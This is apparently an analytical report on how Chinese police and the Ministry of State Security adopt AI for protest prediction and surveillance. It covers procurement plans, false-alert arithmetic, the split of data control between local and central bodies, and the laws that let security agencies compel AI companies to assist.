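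Much of the project has nothing to do with politics. One part is a phone robot to handle calls from people whose cars are blocked in, which take up much of the operators' time. Other agents would look for missing children, fraud and people at risk of suicide. A bureau can therefore buy a system like this for ordinary reasons and also get a tool for spotting protests. Other Shanghai districts were seeking related tools in 2026. The Minhang police planned to spend 1.38 million yuan on a system of AI agents for police work. The Huangpu police budgeted 4.13 million yuan for AI to search electronic files, explaining that staff couldn't get through them in time and were missing key information.

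### Huawei's model of how trouble develops

A second use of large models is to analyze the order of events. Zhang Zhenbo of Huawei and Cai Bin of the Guangdong provincial police (2026) describe an early-warning model in *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用*, a four-page journal article. The model takes in structured data, such as tables, and unstructured data, such as free text. It uses a modified transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to link events into chains, and then produces a warning with a risk level.

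A chain might consist of a wage complaint, then a second complaint, then forty people from the same firm booking seats on one bus. Each event is harmless by itself, and the order is what gives the plan away. (This example isn't from the article.)

Zhang and Cai also use contrastive learning, which trains the model on many pairs of cases so that it learns to place similar ones close together and different ones far apart. They want the model to distinguish cases that look nearly alike, such as an angry customer who will calm down and one who won't. They then shrink the model so that it can process data as it arrives.

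They report that the model beat traditional methods on accuracy, response time and how easily people can understand its results, but in the abstract they give no figures and name no city where police use it. The article is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict a protest, though it is good evidence that Huawei and a provincial police department are working on this together.

### Plans, sales and working systems

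Patents are the weakest evidence that police have a tool, but they show what people in the field are trying to build. The China Media Project found a patent document from December 2025 in which the Fujian Police Academy proposes to detect "potential mass incidents", an official phrase for protests, strikes and riots. An AI system would analyze sound, camera footage and official reports and warn police as a crowd forms. If it missed a crowd, it would reanalyze the recordings to improve its detection.

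A law university in Chongqing has designed a system to watch petitioners, the people who bring complaints to the government. It would rate someone as high risk for posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, going a year without steady work, or staying indoors for a week. Many people who are only ill, poor or annoyed would also meet these criteria.

In one patent, Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents", although the China Media Project thinks police would more likely choose Chinese models such as DeepSeek because they would worry about leaks. In another, Henan Songshan Laboratory, a state-owned lab that the China Media Project links to the PLA, proposed using language models to track migrant workers and parolees. If that link is right, an institution close to the army is designing tools for domestic control,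 which makes it harder to separate police AI from army AI. The China Media Project leaves open whether anyone will fully deploy these systems.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has better evidence that AI is spreading through the justice system, because it draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It describes a chain that runs from police surveillance through the courts to prisons. Beijing is pushing courts to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. The speech-recognition company iFlytek is a major supplier of language models along the chain. If police, courts and prisons share data, a mistaken police label could follow someone into court, where a defence lawyer may find it hard to challenge. Ryan and colleagues also found that the government is developing,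 and in some cases testing, AI that analyses public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean.

Police meet the companies at exhibitions, where the claims are boldest. At the Beijing conference that Wang attended, an MPS researcher said that patrol robots could learn to watch for protest banners. An iFlytek representative said its software could tell when a caller was hinting at a crime without naming it. He also called police reports a valuable source of data for the company. Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked.

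At a Beijing expo in June 2026, the company Tiandy showed a camera that is supposed to measure the heart rate and blood pressure of six people at once. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports Tiandy's claim that the results are more than 90 percent accurate. Even if that's true, the claim covers only pulse and blood pressure, and a fast pulse in a police station doesn't prove much. Another expo, in September 2026, had a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports its makers' claim that it can respond by itself to more than 200 situations, including suspicious behaviour.

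| System | Source | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd warnings from sound and video in Fujian | China Media Project | An idea in a patent |
| Risk profiles from Shanghai's emergency calls | Shanghai police specification | A detailed plan |
| Pudong's warning and control system | Pudong tender | A plan with a budget |
| Huawei and Guangdong's event-chain model | Zhang Zhenbo and Cai | An experiment, with no figures in the abstract |
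| Camera that reads vital signs | Zhang | A demonstration and a seller's claim |
| Profiles of phone users in Dongguan | Wang | A sale |
| Storage for WeChat and Douyin data in Jintan | Jintan police | A sale |
| Camera network in Beihai | Beihai police | A working system and a planned expansion |
| Xinjiang's joint operations platform | Human Rights Watch and leaked documents | A working system that led to mass detention |

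Most of the systems in use are older and simpler, while most of the language-model systems are only planned. This may be partly because police reveal more when they are looking for a supplier than when a system is already running.

In *AI-empowered safety*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji Jing (2026) writes that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI as a main driver of public safety. A national total can't show whether AI contributed to the fall. Testing that would require comparing cities that adopted AI with similar cities that didn't. Crime figures also don't measure how well the police foresee protests. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mei (2026) warns that relying on AI might create new vulnerabilities for the party even as it removes old ones.

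### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even a very good system would struggle to predict who will join a protest, because so few people do. If 500 people in a city of 10 million were going to join one, a system that flagged 90 percent of them and only 0.5 percent of everyone else would produce 450 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones. More than 99 percent of its alerts would be wrong.

If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, officers would need about 25,200 hours, or 3,150 eight-hour shifts, to get through the whole list. China has roughly 2.6 million frontline police staff for 1.4 billion people. At that ratio, a city of this size would have about 18,600. Checking the list would occupy a sixth of them for a full day, which they could manage before a major party congress but not every week.

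If engineers made the first system precise enough to wrongly flag just 0.05 percent of people, it would produce 5,000 false alerts, and about 8 percent of all its alerts would be right.

The police could also keep the imprecise system and have a language model sort its alerts before any officer sees them. Suppose the model reads the records behind each alert, keeps 90 percent of the correct alerts and discards 95 percent of the false ones. These rates are invented, since no bureau has published real ones. At the ten requests a second that Shanghai wants, the model would process the whole list in under an hour and a half.

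| | 0.5% wrongly flagged | 0.05% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged, then sorted by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| False alerts | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.9% | 8% | 14% |
| Officer hours at 30 minutes each | 25,200 | 2,700 | 1,450 |
| Protesters missed, out of 500 | 50 | 50 | 95 |

Sorting cuts the work by about 94 percent, which makes an unmanageable list short enough for 180 officers to handle. But the police also miss almost twice as many protesters. Six out of seven people on the shorter list still have no plans to protest, so officers would question about 2,500 people needlessly.

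The sorting works this well only if the model uses information that the first system lacked. A model given what people told the emergency operator may well have such information, but one given only the same records of hotel stays and train tickets would probably repeat many of the first system's mistakes.

But police don't need to identify everyone going to a gathering to stop it, and a crowd may be easier to spot than a person. Suppose all 500 protesters work for one building firm with 3,000 employees. At a false-alert rate of 0.5 percent, a firm of that size would normally produce about 15 alerts, but this one produces more than 450. An officer could see that something is happening there without checking the alerts individually, and could go to the firm and ask about the wages.

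This works less well if the protesters come from all over the city and have no visible connection, or if false alerts cluster. They probably would cluster, because the police are looking for migrant workers, petitioners and people with money troubles. A building site full of migrant workers could trigger an alert every month without anyone there planning a protest.

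## Who inside the police system controls the data and software

The police as a whole clearly have the data a model would need, but the MPS in Beijing may not. When a city's software flags a building site where workers may be planning a protest, the alert appears on a screen in that city. Ministry officials may learn of it within the hour, read about it a week later in a tidied-up summary, or never hear of it, depending on where the records are stored, who can search them and who decides what to pass on.

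### Separate systems, bought separately

Cities and provinces have bought their technology from different companies, so their systems can't always exchange data. Weber (2025) points out in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that even within one city, the police often use software that doesn't work with other city services. Much of this is due to how the police are funded. Under dual leadership, the local government largely controls a police bureau's budget, and a bureau that wants new software usually writes its own requirements and invites its own bids, as the police in Pudong, Beihai and Jintan did.

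Branches of the same bureau also buy separately. Shanghai's municipal police want language models to read emergency calls, and the city's traffic police want AI of their own to predict congestion, spot violations and analyse accidents, according to their specification for a 2026 upgrade, *公安交通执法管理系统*. (They write several terms as bare initials, such as "JK", which probably stands for the Chinese word for surveillance. Anyone searching procurement sites for the full word would miss it.)

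Police in Xinmin, a small city under Shenyang in the north-east, used to answer emergency calls to 110 and road-accident calls to 122 in separate offices on unconnected systems. If two drivers crashed and then started fighting, people often had to ring both numbers, and commanders couldn't see both sets of data at once. The bureau has since moved its nine traffic call-takers into the main command hall, which has 18 screens and more than 9,000 video feeds. Xinmin was the first of Shenyang's county-level areas to do this, according to *打破警种壁垒 释放双警效能* (2026), an article in the newspaper 法治日报 (Legal Daily). Some of the others may still have two systems.

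Police also still travel to collect data. In early 2026, officers in Hulunbuir, a city in Inner Mongolia, were investigating a gambling ring. More than ten members of their data team went to places around the country and came away with 114 million records, which they cleaned and linked. In 12 days they had evidence against 17 people with criminal records, and the police later arrested more than 60 suspects. The ministry's newspaper, *People's Public Security News* (2026), presents this as a success, and it was one. But if the ministry had a national store with all those records in it, the team could have stayed at home. (Some of the records may have come from companies or seized devices, so the case is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

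### A workaround

In a RAND study published on 30 November 2026, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei write that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. They call intelligentization, the official word for building AI into police or military work, "a workaround, not a restructuring". One purpose of the new platforms is to give the central authorities a better view.

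A restructuring would change who hires, pays and promotes a city's police chief, while a workaround leaves the chief in place and sets up a data feed that bypasses the chief.

China's leadership can take control of security forces away from local officials when it wants to. Local party committees used to choose the heads of state security bureaus, set the bureaus' staffing, and pay salaries and pensions from local funds. Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical* describes the Ministry of State Security as having struggled to shape its own bureaucracy. Local leaders have since lost their power over those appointments and their command of the People's Armed Police. The ordinary police went through no comparable change. A guess is that no ministry would want to run them from Beijing, because they direct traffic and issue identity cards as well as watching dissidents.

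### Two decades of joining records

The ministry has been trying to get information from its own bureaus since long before language models existed. In the 1980s and 1990s, each branch of the police had an intelligence office that worked only for that branch. Schwarck (2017) writes in *Behind the Golden Shield* that officers commonly saw information as the property of whoever collected it. They threw away information they had no use for, or kept it from other branches for fear of helping a rival.

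In 2004 a national meeting of police chiefs produced a plan for a shared intelligence system, which would use the network that the Golden Shield project was building. The model was "intelligence-led policing", a British method from the 1990s. Analysts combine reports from every branch, chiefs use the analysis to decide where to send officers, and the officers' findings go back to the analysts. The police set up integrated intelligence departments at central, provincial, city and county level to do this. One Chinese analyst put their staff at 28,000 in 2015. At regular meetings the departments receive tasks from above and tell intelligence collectors what to look for.

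Schwarck concluded that centralised authority over intelligence gives every department and jurisdiction the same information and quality of analysis. That seems overstated, because years later Xinmin's dispatchers couldn't see their own colleagues' traffic data. Schwarck's article also relies heavily on Chinese police scholars, who may describe how the system should work rather than how it does. The reform did give the ministry an office in each bureau whose job includes sending information upwards, which it hadn't had before. But the analysts in a county's office still work in the county's bureau.

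The next project, Police Cloud, moved police data to shared cloud servers. Shandong province started in 2013, and police across the country followed. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy Target Dissent* (2017), the system collects medical histories, supermarket memberships and delivery records, and links much of this to people's national ID numbers.

*Police Cloud* (Bernot, 2024) examined 10 government documents and 277 newspaper articles about the Police Cloud project. It found that the project "began to tackle" the deep-rooted difficulty of sharing information across levels of government. This is modest progress after several years' work, and the articles may overstate it, because Chinese newspapers are unlikely to dwell on police projects that fail. The paper also found that the ministry aimed to keep its autonomy and control over the private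 companies involved.

When the ministry pushed for "smart policing" in 2017, it was still trying to get provincial bureaus to clean up their data and adopt common formats, so that every bureau in the country could eventually work with the same data. NetAskari, who call the provincial bureaus "notoriously fragmented", wrote in December 2025 that this work was still going on.

Some provinces may have got further than the ministry. In October 2025, Fujian launched a platform that the province built and its cities and counties use. It connects 11 systems from seven provincial departments and links public-order centres at four levels, from the province down to the township. Because everyone uses the same platform, warnings from a big port and a mountain county should arrive in the same form. But the police aren't in charge of it. A deputy head of Fujian's political-legal commission described the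 platform at a Beijing exhibition, in a speech collected in 法治日报's *2026政法智能化建设技术装备及成果展经验分享摘编* (2026). Sichuan's commission explained at the same event how it was trying to get case data to pass between departments.

Some data now also crosses provincial borders. Weber writes that Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, were the first to work on sharing "big data", and that Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang, with 174 million, came next. Weber says the party can monitor these people, about a fifth of China's population, through "a single pair of screens". That figure is the two areas' total population and doesn't measure how much anyone can see about the people there. Weber doesn't specify which records the provinces share, which matters because traffic counts, for example, are much less sensitive than emergency calls. Progress elsewhere is uneven. Information from Tibet, for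 example, still has to pass through layers of officials.

The ministry already offers some services nationally. The national anti-fraud centre's official app now includes an AI tool that helps users check suspicious content, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). Fraud is probably the easiest place to start, because scammers work across provincial borders and a mayor has much less to lose when a resident reports a strange phone call than when Beijing hears about a strike.

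### Joined up for the mayor

Combining data doesn't necessarily send it to Beijing. In *Information capacity and social order*, Chen and Greitens (2022) studied why local officials in China adopt platforms that combine information. The officials' problem was "information islands", meaning that different parts of the bureaucracy held data without sharing it, rather than a shortage of data. The platforms strengthened local government by helping it hold its own departments to account and get better at defusing protests.

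The newspaper opinion piece *以数智化夯实城市善治根基* (Zhang Yuguang and Lu Hui, 2026) describes a system run by Guangzhou's data bureau that pools records from the police, the welfare offices and other departments. Ningbo has collected more than 5.1 billion records from 41 departments for a platform that helps settle disputes. Baiquan, a county in Heilongjiang, developed its own platform, and its staff send a monthly report on risks directly to the county's party and government leaders.

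AI agents could take this further by making the police's AI one part of a system that city hall runs. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one "superagent" coordinates other agents that carry out decisions, and it chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. Weber describes how a police agent could work alongside transport and commercial agents in such a system.

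A mayor with an integrated data platform may learn about a planned protest earlier than before and still tell Beijing nothing. If the city's AI improves faster than the flow of data to the ministry, the ministry will know less relative to the mayor than it did when both relied on paper.

### Whether AI lets Beijing see past local officials

Weber predicts that AI will let Beijing monitor events across the country without relying on local officials. Party leaders want to watch directly because bureaucrats who want promotion have a reason to play down a riot in their reports. Weber also expects the party to set up a national digital command centre soon. If every city sent its raw footage and call records there, whoever ran the centre could use one model to analyse all of it and would be the single national holder of police data.

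Language models make it technically easier to combine records from different cities. Older programs need every city to fill in the same fields in the same format, which is why the ministry has spent so long on standards. A language model can read one city's tables and another city's free text and work out that both describe a wage dispute, so incompatible software matters less. But someone with the authority to share the records still has to give the model access to them.

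A study of a different policy gives Weber's prediction some support. Zhu and colleagues studied a poverty-relief monitoring platform that combines data from several departments and lets officials at different levels view and add information. From 57 interviews with officials and citizens, they found that the platform made the identification of poor households more accurate. Local officials presumably find it harder to list a relative who doesn't qualify when other departments' records appear beside the relative's name. But citizens can also use that platform, whereas nobody in China can look up their own police risk profile and complain that it's wrong. A police platform would therefore lack one of the checks that may have made the poverty platform work.

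The opposite prediction is that each bureau will build its own AI and hide bad news as before. There is plenty of evidence for the first part. Hebei shares data with Beijing, but its police forces also build their own tools. *河北公安机关持续推进民意智感中心建设*, from Hebei's police department (2026), reports that the Shijiazhuang police developed six models to analyse public complaints and that the Xiong'an police built an agent for similar work. Hulunbuir's data team has built models for drug cases and for controlling drones. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) found institutions across the country proposing variations of the same predictive system.

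Even in Xinjiang, where the authorities have long had a region-wide platform, local bureaus entered 53 of their own models in a police data contest that ended in September 2026. The categories included counterterrorism and "stability maintenance". However, 法治日报's *新疆公安机关举办大数据智能化应用大赛* (2026) also reports that the regional police department plans to pool more data and spread successful models. A contest is an easy way for a department to find out what its bureaus have built, and it may then take over the best models.

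Hiding bad news is harder to document, but police using AI would still have many ways to do it. Suppose a city's software gives a planned gathering a risk score of 74, and the city must report any score above 70 to the province. If the city's police can raise the threshold to 80, they can avoid reporting the gathering without falsifying anything. They could also file a worker's threat to march on city hall as an ordinary wage complaint, or mark the case as closed after one phone call.

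Some published success rates are suspiciously high. Shijiazhuang's police say they fixed 98.49 percent of the problems in about 24,000 requests, and Baiquan county claims to resolve at least 98.5 percent of disputes. These figures may be true, but they are also what one would expect if the officials who need good figures also decide when a problem counts as solved.

Much of the most useful information also comes from people. In the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *China's Policing At Home and Abroad* (2026), the political scientist Viola Rothschild describes a partly overlapping patchwork of police, auxiliaries, volunteers and grid workers who watch neighbourhoods. Grassroots police often lack money and training. A camera can show Beijing that 300 people are standing outside a factory, but Beijing will learn that the owner is the mayor's brother-in-law only if somebody writes it down.

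### What would settle it

Control of the data and software depends largely on what a city sends to higher levels of the police system. There are three basic arrangements, and the ministry could use different ones for different kinds of data.

| What the city sends | What the ministry can learn | How the city can still hide trouble | Who has custody of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reports and totals | Whatever the city includes | Leave it out | The city |
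| Answers to the ministry's searches | Anything it thinks to ask about | Keep records out of the searchable database | The city, while the ministry has use |
| Raw calls, footage and records as they arrive | Events that local officials haven't yet described | Fail to record something in the first place | Both, so the ministry could run its own model |

Weber's prediction requires the third arrangement for politically sensitive data across most of the country. To test this, researchers could look in contracts for requirements that raw records flow to the ministry automatically, and for rules on whether a city can change a threshold or delete an entry without Beijing noticing. They could also check who pays for the servers, since the ministry can more easily insist on access if it pays for them.

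A better test would compare the number of protests that occur with the number Beijing learns about. Suppose people post videos of 100 protests a year in one province, and the province reports 40 of them to the ministry. The province then connects its systems to a national centre. If the ministry now learns of 80 protests while the number of videos stays the same, the centre is giving it information that local officials had left out. If the ministry still learns of only 40, while the cities' own software detects 90, local officials are keeping the software's information to themselves. Provinces that connect later would serve as a comparison. The internal reports are secret, so outsiders would probably need a leak to run this test.

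Announcements that officials have been punished for covering up unrest offer a rough test, because they might reveal whether Beijing's evidence came from a data platform or from petitioners and inspectors. If the evidence regularly came first from a platform, that would support Weber's view. So would a fall in the number of inspection teams, because leaders who trusted the data would have less need to send people to check.

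For now, the evidence fits local ownership better. Police bureaus are building and buying their own models in 2026, and the clearest successes in joining data are within cities and provinces. But the national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for government data to move across departments, levels and regions. If a national centre opens with access to raw police records, the balance could shift towards central control within a few years, much faster than the ministry could reorganise its bureaus.

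The leadership also has a reason not to centralise the data. Weber notes that the security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints direct anger away from Beijing. An unpaid worker can believe that the central leaders would help if they knew. That belief becomes hard to maintain once Beijing has a national centre that visibly collects everything.

A national centre would not necessarily belong to the Ministry of Public Security. Weber expects the party to create it but does not name the body that would run it. Fujian put its provincial platform under the political-legal commission, and Xi could do the same nationally. A party body would then hold the country's police data, and the minister of public security would be able to use it.

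## What the Ministry of State Security does with AI and can demand from companies

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) appoints the heads of its own local bureaus, so it doesn't have to persuade city governments to share data, as the police ministry does. Chinese law also obliges companies to help it. In principle, this gives it an easier route to a powerful AI model than the police have. It's much harder to tell which AI systems the MSS already uses.

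### A front institute and 21 papers

*The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) searched a large database of Chinese academic papers for authors who gave a security body as their employer. It found tens of thousands of AI papers from the police and the armed forces, but only 21 papers by MSS authors between January 2005 and June 2020, so it left the ministry out of its analysis.

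A search like this misses scientists who publish under another employer's name, and at least one institute seems to let MSS staff use its name. The Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA) presents itself as a research body for communications and information security. *BIETA* (Thorne, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the institute is almost certainly affiliated with the MSS, very likely led by it, and likely a front for the ministry's First Research Institute.

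The evidence linking BIETA to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is circumstantial but consistent. BIETA's address is next to, or inside, the compound in north-west Beijing that almost certainly houses the ministry's headquarters. Thorne looked at more than 20 people who have worked for BIETA and judged that three were almost certainly or very likely MSS personnel and that a fourth possibly was. One of them, Wu Shizhong, ran the ministry's science and technology bureau in 2009 and probably until 2016. BIETA also works with a university that the MSS runs.

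Much of BIETA's published work is on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary file such as a photograph. Spies can use it to communicate, and hackers can use it to smuggle in malicious software. BIETA's researchers have also studied how to detect doctored videos and fabricated images. In 2016, as the campaign of mass detention in Xinjiang was building up, they co-wrote a paper on using a neural network to read lines of Uyghur text. Reading one script is a narrow task, so the paper is weak evidence that the institute could run or adapt a large general-purpose model. It does suggest that the ministry was interested in AI for domestic surveillance ten years ago.

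Thorne thinks BIETA helps show how the ministry organises its technology. Researchers at the centre develop tools, and the MSS then distributes them to provincial bureaus, whose officers and contractors run the operations. If the MSS obtained a powerful model, it could distribute access in the same way. A city police bureau, by contrast, usually has to find its own supplier. (BIETA's customers aren't all spies. Its subsidiary has also tried to supply the army with foreign software for simulating battlefields and communication networks.)

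### Dossiers on people near the embassies

The best public account of what MSS officers want from AI comes from internal memos that the New York Times obtained and described in December 2023. The memos cover meetings with technology contractors during the pandemic, where officers complained that the cameras watching foreign diplomats, soldiers and spies in Beijing's embassy district weren't good enough. They asked for an AI program that would instantly produce a dossier on every person of interest in the area and analyse that person's habits, using number plates, phone data, contacts and camera footage. The officers wanted to use the profiles to choose targets and find those targets' weaknesses.

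This is good evidence that the ministry wants such a system, but much weaker evidence that it has one that works. Its task is easier than what city police are attempting, though. Suppose 5,000 people regularly spend time in the embassy district, and 250 of them are foreign intelligence officers or their contacts. A system that flags 90 percent of those 250 and 0.5 percent of everyone else would produce 225 correct alerts and about 24 false ones, so about nine alerts in ten would be right. If the police used the same system to look for 500 protesters in a city of 10 million, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right.

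These numbers are invented, and a real system would probably miss more spies, because they try harder than unpaid builders to look ordinary. Even so, the MSS often works with short lists of people it already has a reason to watch, so it can get value from AI that would give a police station more false alarms than it could handle.

Contractors do some of this work. BIETA hired NSFocus, one of China's leading cybersecurity companies, for one or more projects between 2013 and 2017, though Thorne couldn't establish what they involved. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of another company, i-Soon, with hacking, and said i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS or the police ministry. Such arrangements complicate the question of custody, because a contractor that sells to both ministries may let each use a tool while keeping the tool itself.

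Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign, but it didn't attribute the campaign to the MSS.

### What the law obliges an AI company to do

If an MSS officer asks an AI company for the chat history of a customer whom the ministry suspects of spying, the company has to help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in the translation quoted in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security. The Counter-Espionage Law likewise requires them to "support and assist" counter-espionage work. Greitens notes that a 2023 revision extended that law to more kinds of espionage and more potential targets.

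Officers investigating a spying case can collect data and inspect a company's equipment. If the company refuses to hand over data, the Data Security Law allows a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. That is a small sum for a big AI company, but anyone who obstructs intelligence work can also be detained for up to 15 days.

Suppose the officer returns a month later and asks for a copy of the company's best unreleased model, to run on the ministry's own machines. The company would have to hand over the model's parameters (weights), which are the most valuable thing an AI company owns. Neither law mentions weights. The officer could argue that a copy counts as support. The company's lawyers could reply that the intelligence law requires help only "in accordance with law", so the officer needs a more specific power. They could also argue that a model isn't evidence about any particular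 spy.

The nearest thing to a specific power is the requisitioning article of the Counter-Espionage Law, which lets state security bodies take over vehicles, communications equipment, sites, buildings "and so on", and install their own equipment where necessary. A data centre is a site, so the ministry might be able to take over part of one. But the article also requires officers to pay for what they take and return it when the task is over. The drafters clearly had cars and offices in mind, and the rule fits badly with something an officer can copy onto a drive, such as an AI model.

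Under both laws, people who help must also keep what they learn secret. If a company let the ministry into its systems, its engineers couldn't legally warn customers and might not be able to tell most of their colleagues. It's unclear whether the ministry could demand permanent access, such as a hidden feed of what users type, or only help with individual cases.

Remler writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse when the party asks. This is probably right about open refusal, though it's more a judgement about Chinese politics than a reading of the laws. Companies can still resist quietly by taking months over a request, providing last year's model, or asking a friendly ministry to object that the demand will hurt China in its competition with the United States. Remler accepts that practical obstacles slow the army's adoption of civilian technology,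 and the MSS would presumably face some too.

### The police and the army have similar rights

The National Intelligence Law's definition of an intelligence body includes the intelligence units of the police and the armed forces as well as the MSS, so a general could rely on the same duty to assist as an MSS officer. The Counter-Espionage Law, by contrast, favours the MSS, because it puts state security bodies in charge of counter-espionage and gives the police and the military a supporting role.

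The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to both the police and the MSS when they are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Rules from 2018 also let the police routinely inspect internet companies' network security. They can enter offices and machine rooms, ask questions and copy records without suspecting anybody of spying. The police may well have more power than the MSS in daily contact with AI companies.

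The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first version with an article on AI. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the article supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It states policy and does not give the police or the MSS the power to take models.

| Rules | Who can use them | What an AI company has to do |
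|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | MSS, police intelligence, military intelligence | Support intelligence work and keep it secret |
| Counter-Espionage Law | Mainly the MSS | Provide data in spying cases, accept inspections, give up sites and equipment for a time |
| Cybersecurity Law | Police and MSS | Give technical support in security and criminal cases |
| Police inspection rules of 2018 | Police | Admit inspectors and let them copy records |
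| Generative AI measures of 2023 | Cyberspace Administration, police and other regulators | Explain training data and algorithms, and give technical help |

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has the most direct authority over AI models. It keeps a central register of public-facing AI products, and developers have to pass its security assessment before they launch one. Remler reads the rules of 2022 and 2023 as giving the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The 2023 measures are less explicit, requiring companies to explain their data and how their algorithms work, and to provide "necessary" technical and data support. Seven government bodies, including the police ministry but not the MSS, issued those measures together.

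### Models that anyone can download

The ministry doesn't need any legal power to obtain many of China's best models. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers and describes their systems as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, works with Huawei's chips and scored just behind leading American models of the time on popular coding tests. It has 744 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the whole model fits on a single large hard drive.

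An MSS engineer could have copied the model's open weights on the day they were released. With enough chips to run it, the ministry would have had custody of a model close to the best available, and the developer couldn't have switched it off. But a police technician or an army researcher could have done the same that day. Open weights reduce the value of legal power over companies, because chips and skilled staff become the main obstacles.

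The law matters more for models that companies keep to themselves. These may be much stronger than the public ones, and a company might also have trained a version on private data. The ministry could also ask for engineers, because the team that built a model needs far less time to adapt it for reading intercepted messages than officers working from the public instructions.

### Who stops AI researchers from travelling

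The government's new limits on AI experts' travel also give it some control over AI, because a model is worth much less without people who understand it. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but didn't forbid it. By May 2026 some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Some engineers previously only had to report their plans.

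China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. Extending such restrictions to people in private firms is unusual, and officials seem to be choosing them individually, by their importance to the country. A junior researcher with a rare skill could be on the list while the head of sales isn't. Drawing up such a list requires somebody in government to know who does what inside each laboratory.

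In late September, Bloomberg reported that the restrictions had spread to the families of some AI and chip executives, whose spouses and children now need approval even for a short holiday abroad (summarised in 吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Sources expected the list to grow, though it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every family. Executives whose families need this approval have a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

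Who signs isn't public. The May report mentions only "government agencies". Its reporters asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment and got no reply, but that is the obvious ministry to ask about technology companies, so the request is only weak evidence that it signs.

The legal changes of 2026 don't settle it either. Rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. New exit rules followed on 15 September. According to the law firm CMS's briefing *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, they let the commerce ministry and "other competent authorities" stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology import or export rules in a way that may endanger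 industrial or technological security. The lawyer Ning Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that these bans have no fixed time limit. By contrast, bans on people who committed crimes abroad that harmed national security last between six months and three years.

The September rules can't easily explain the approvals, because most of the engineers haven't broken any export rule. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, also conclude that the rules don't permit a ban solely because of someone's occupation or employer. The Cyberspace Administration gave ordinary travellers similar reassurance before the rules took effect, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But a Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, argued in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*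 (2026) that the rules legalise what border officers were already doing and give agencies more discretion. Taiwan isn't a neutral judge of Beijing's intentions, but the phrase "other competent authorities" does give agencies plenty of discretion.

The Counter-Espionage Law fits the reported restrictions better. It lets the MSS bar Chinese citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or cause a major loss to national interests, even if they have done nothing wrong. An engineer who has memorised how a leading model works could be barred on those grounds, so the MSS was plausibly involved in the list. But several ministries have some claim to decide who may travel, and no report shows that the MSS used this power. Whichever ministry decides, the officers who stop people at the airport belong to the National Immigration Administration, which the police ministry manages.

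### Regulator or public warning service

The ministry used to say almost nothing in public. Since July 2023 it has run a WeChat account, where it publishes comic strips as well as warnings about spies. In 2026 AI became one of its regular subjects.

Minister Chen Yixin described six kinds of threat on 15 April in Qiushi, the party's main theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists them, from foreign-backed subversion to the technology contest between great powers. Chen pointed to the use of AI for intelligence, target recognition and combat in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. He wanted security work to move from reacting to events towards "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping". The police want much the same from their software, so the two ministries may compete for similar models.

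In June the ministry warned the public about "AI relay stations". These services resell access to many models through one account, and the operator can read whatever passes through. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that Beijing is extending its scrutiny from developers to the services that connect them with users. That may be right, but the warning was a WeChat article, which isn't a rule and carries no penalty.

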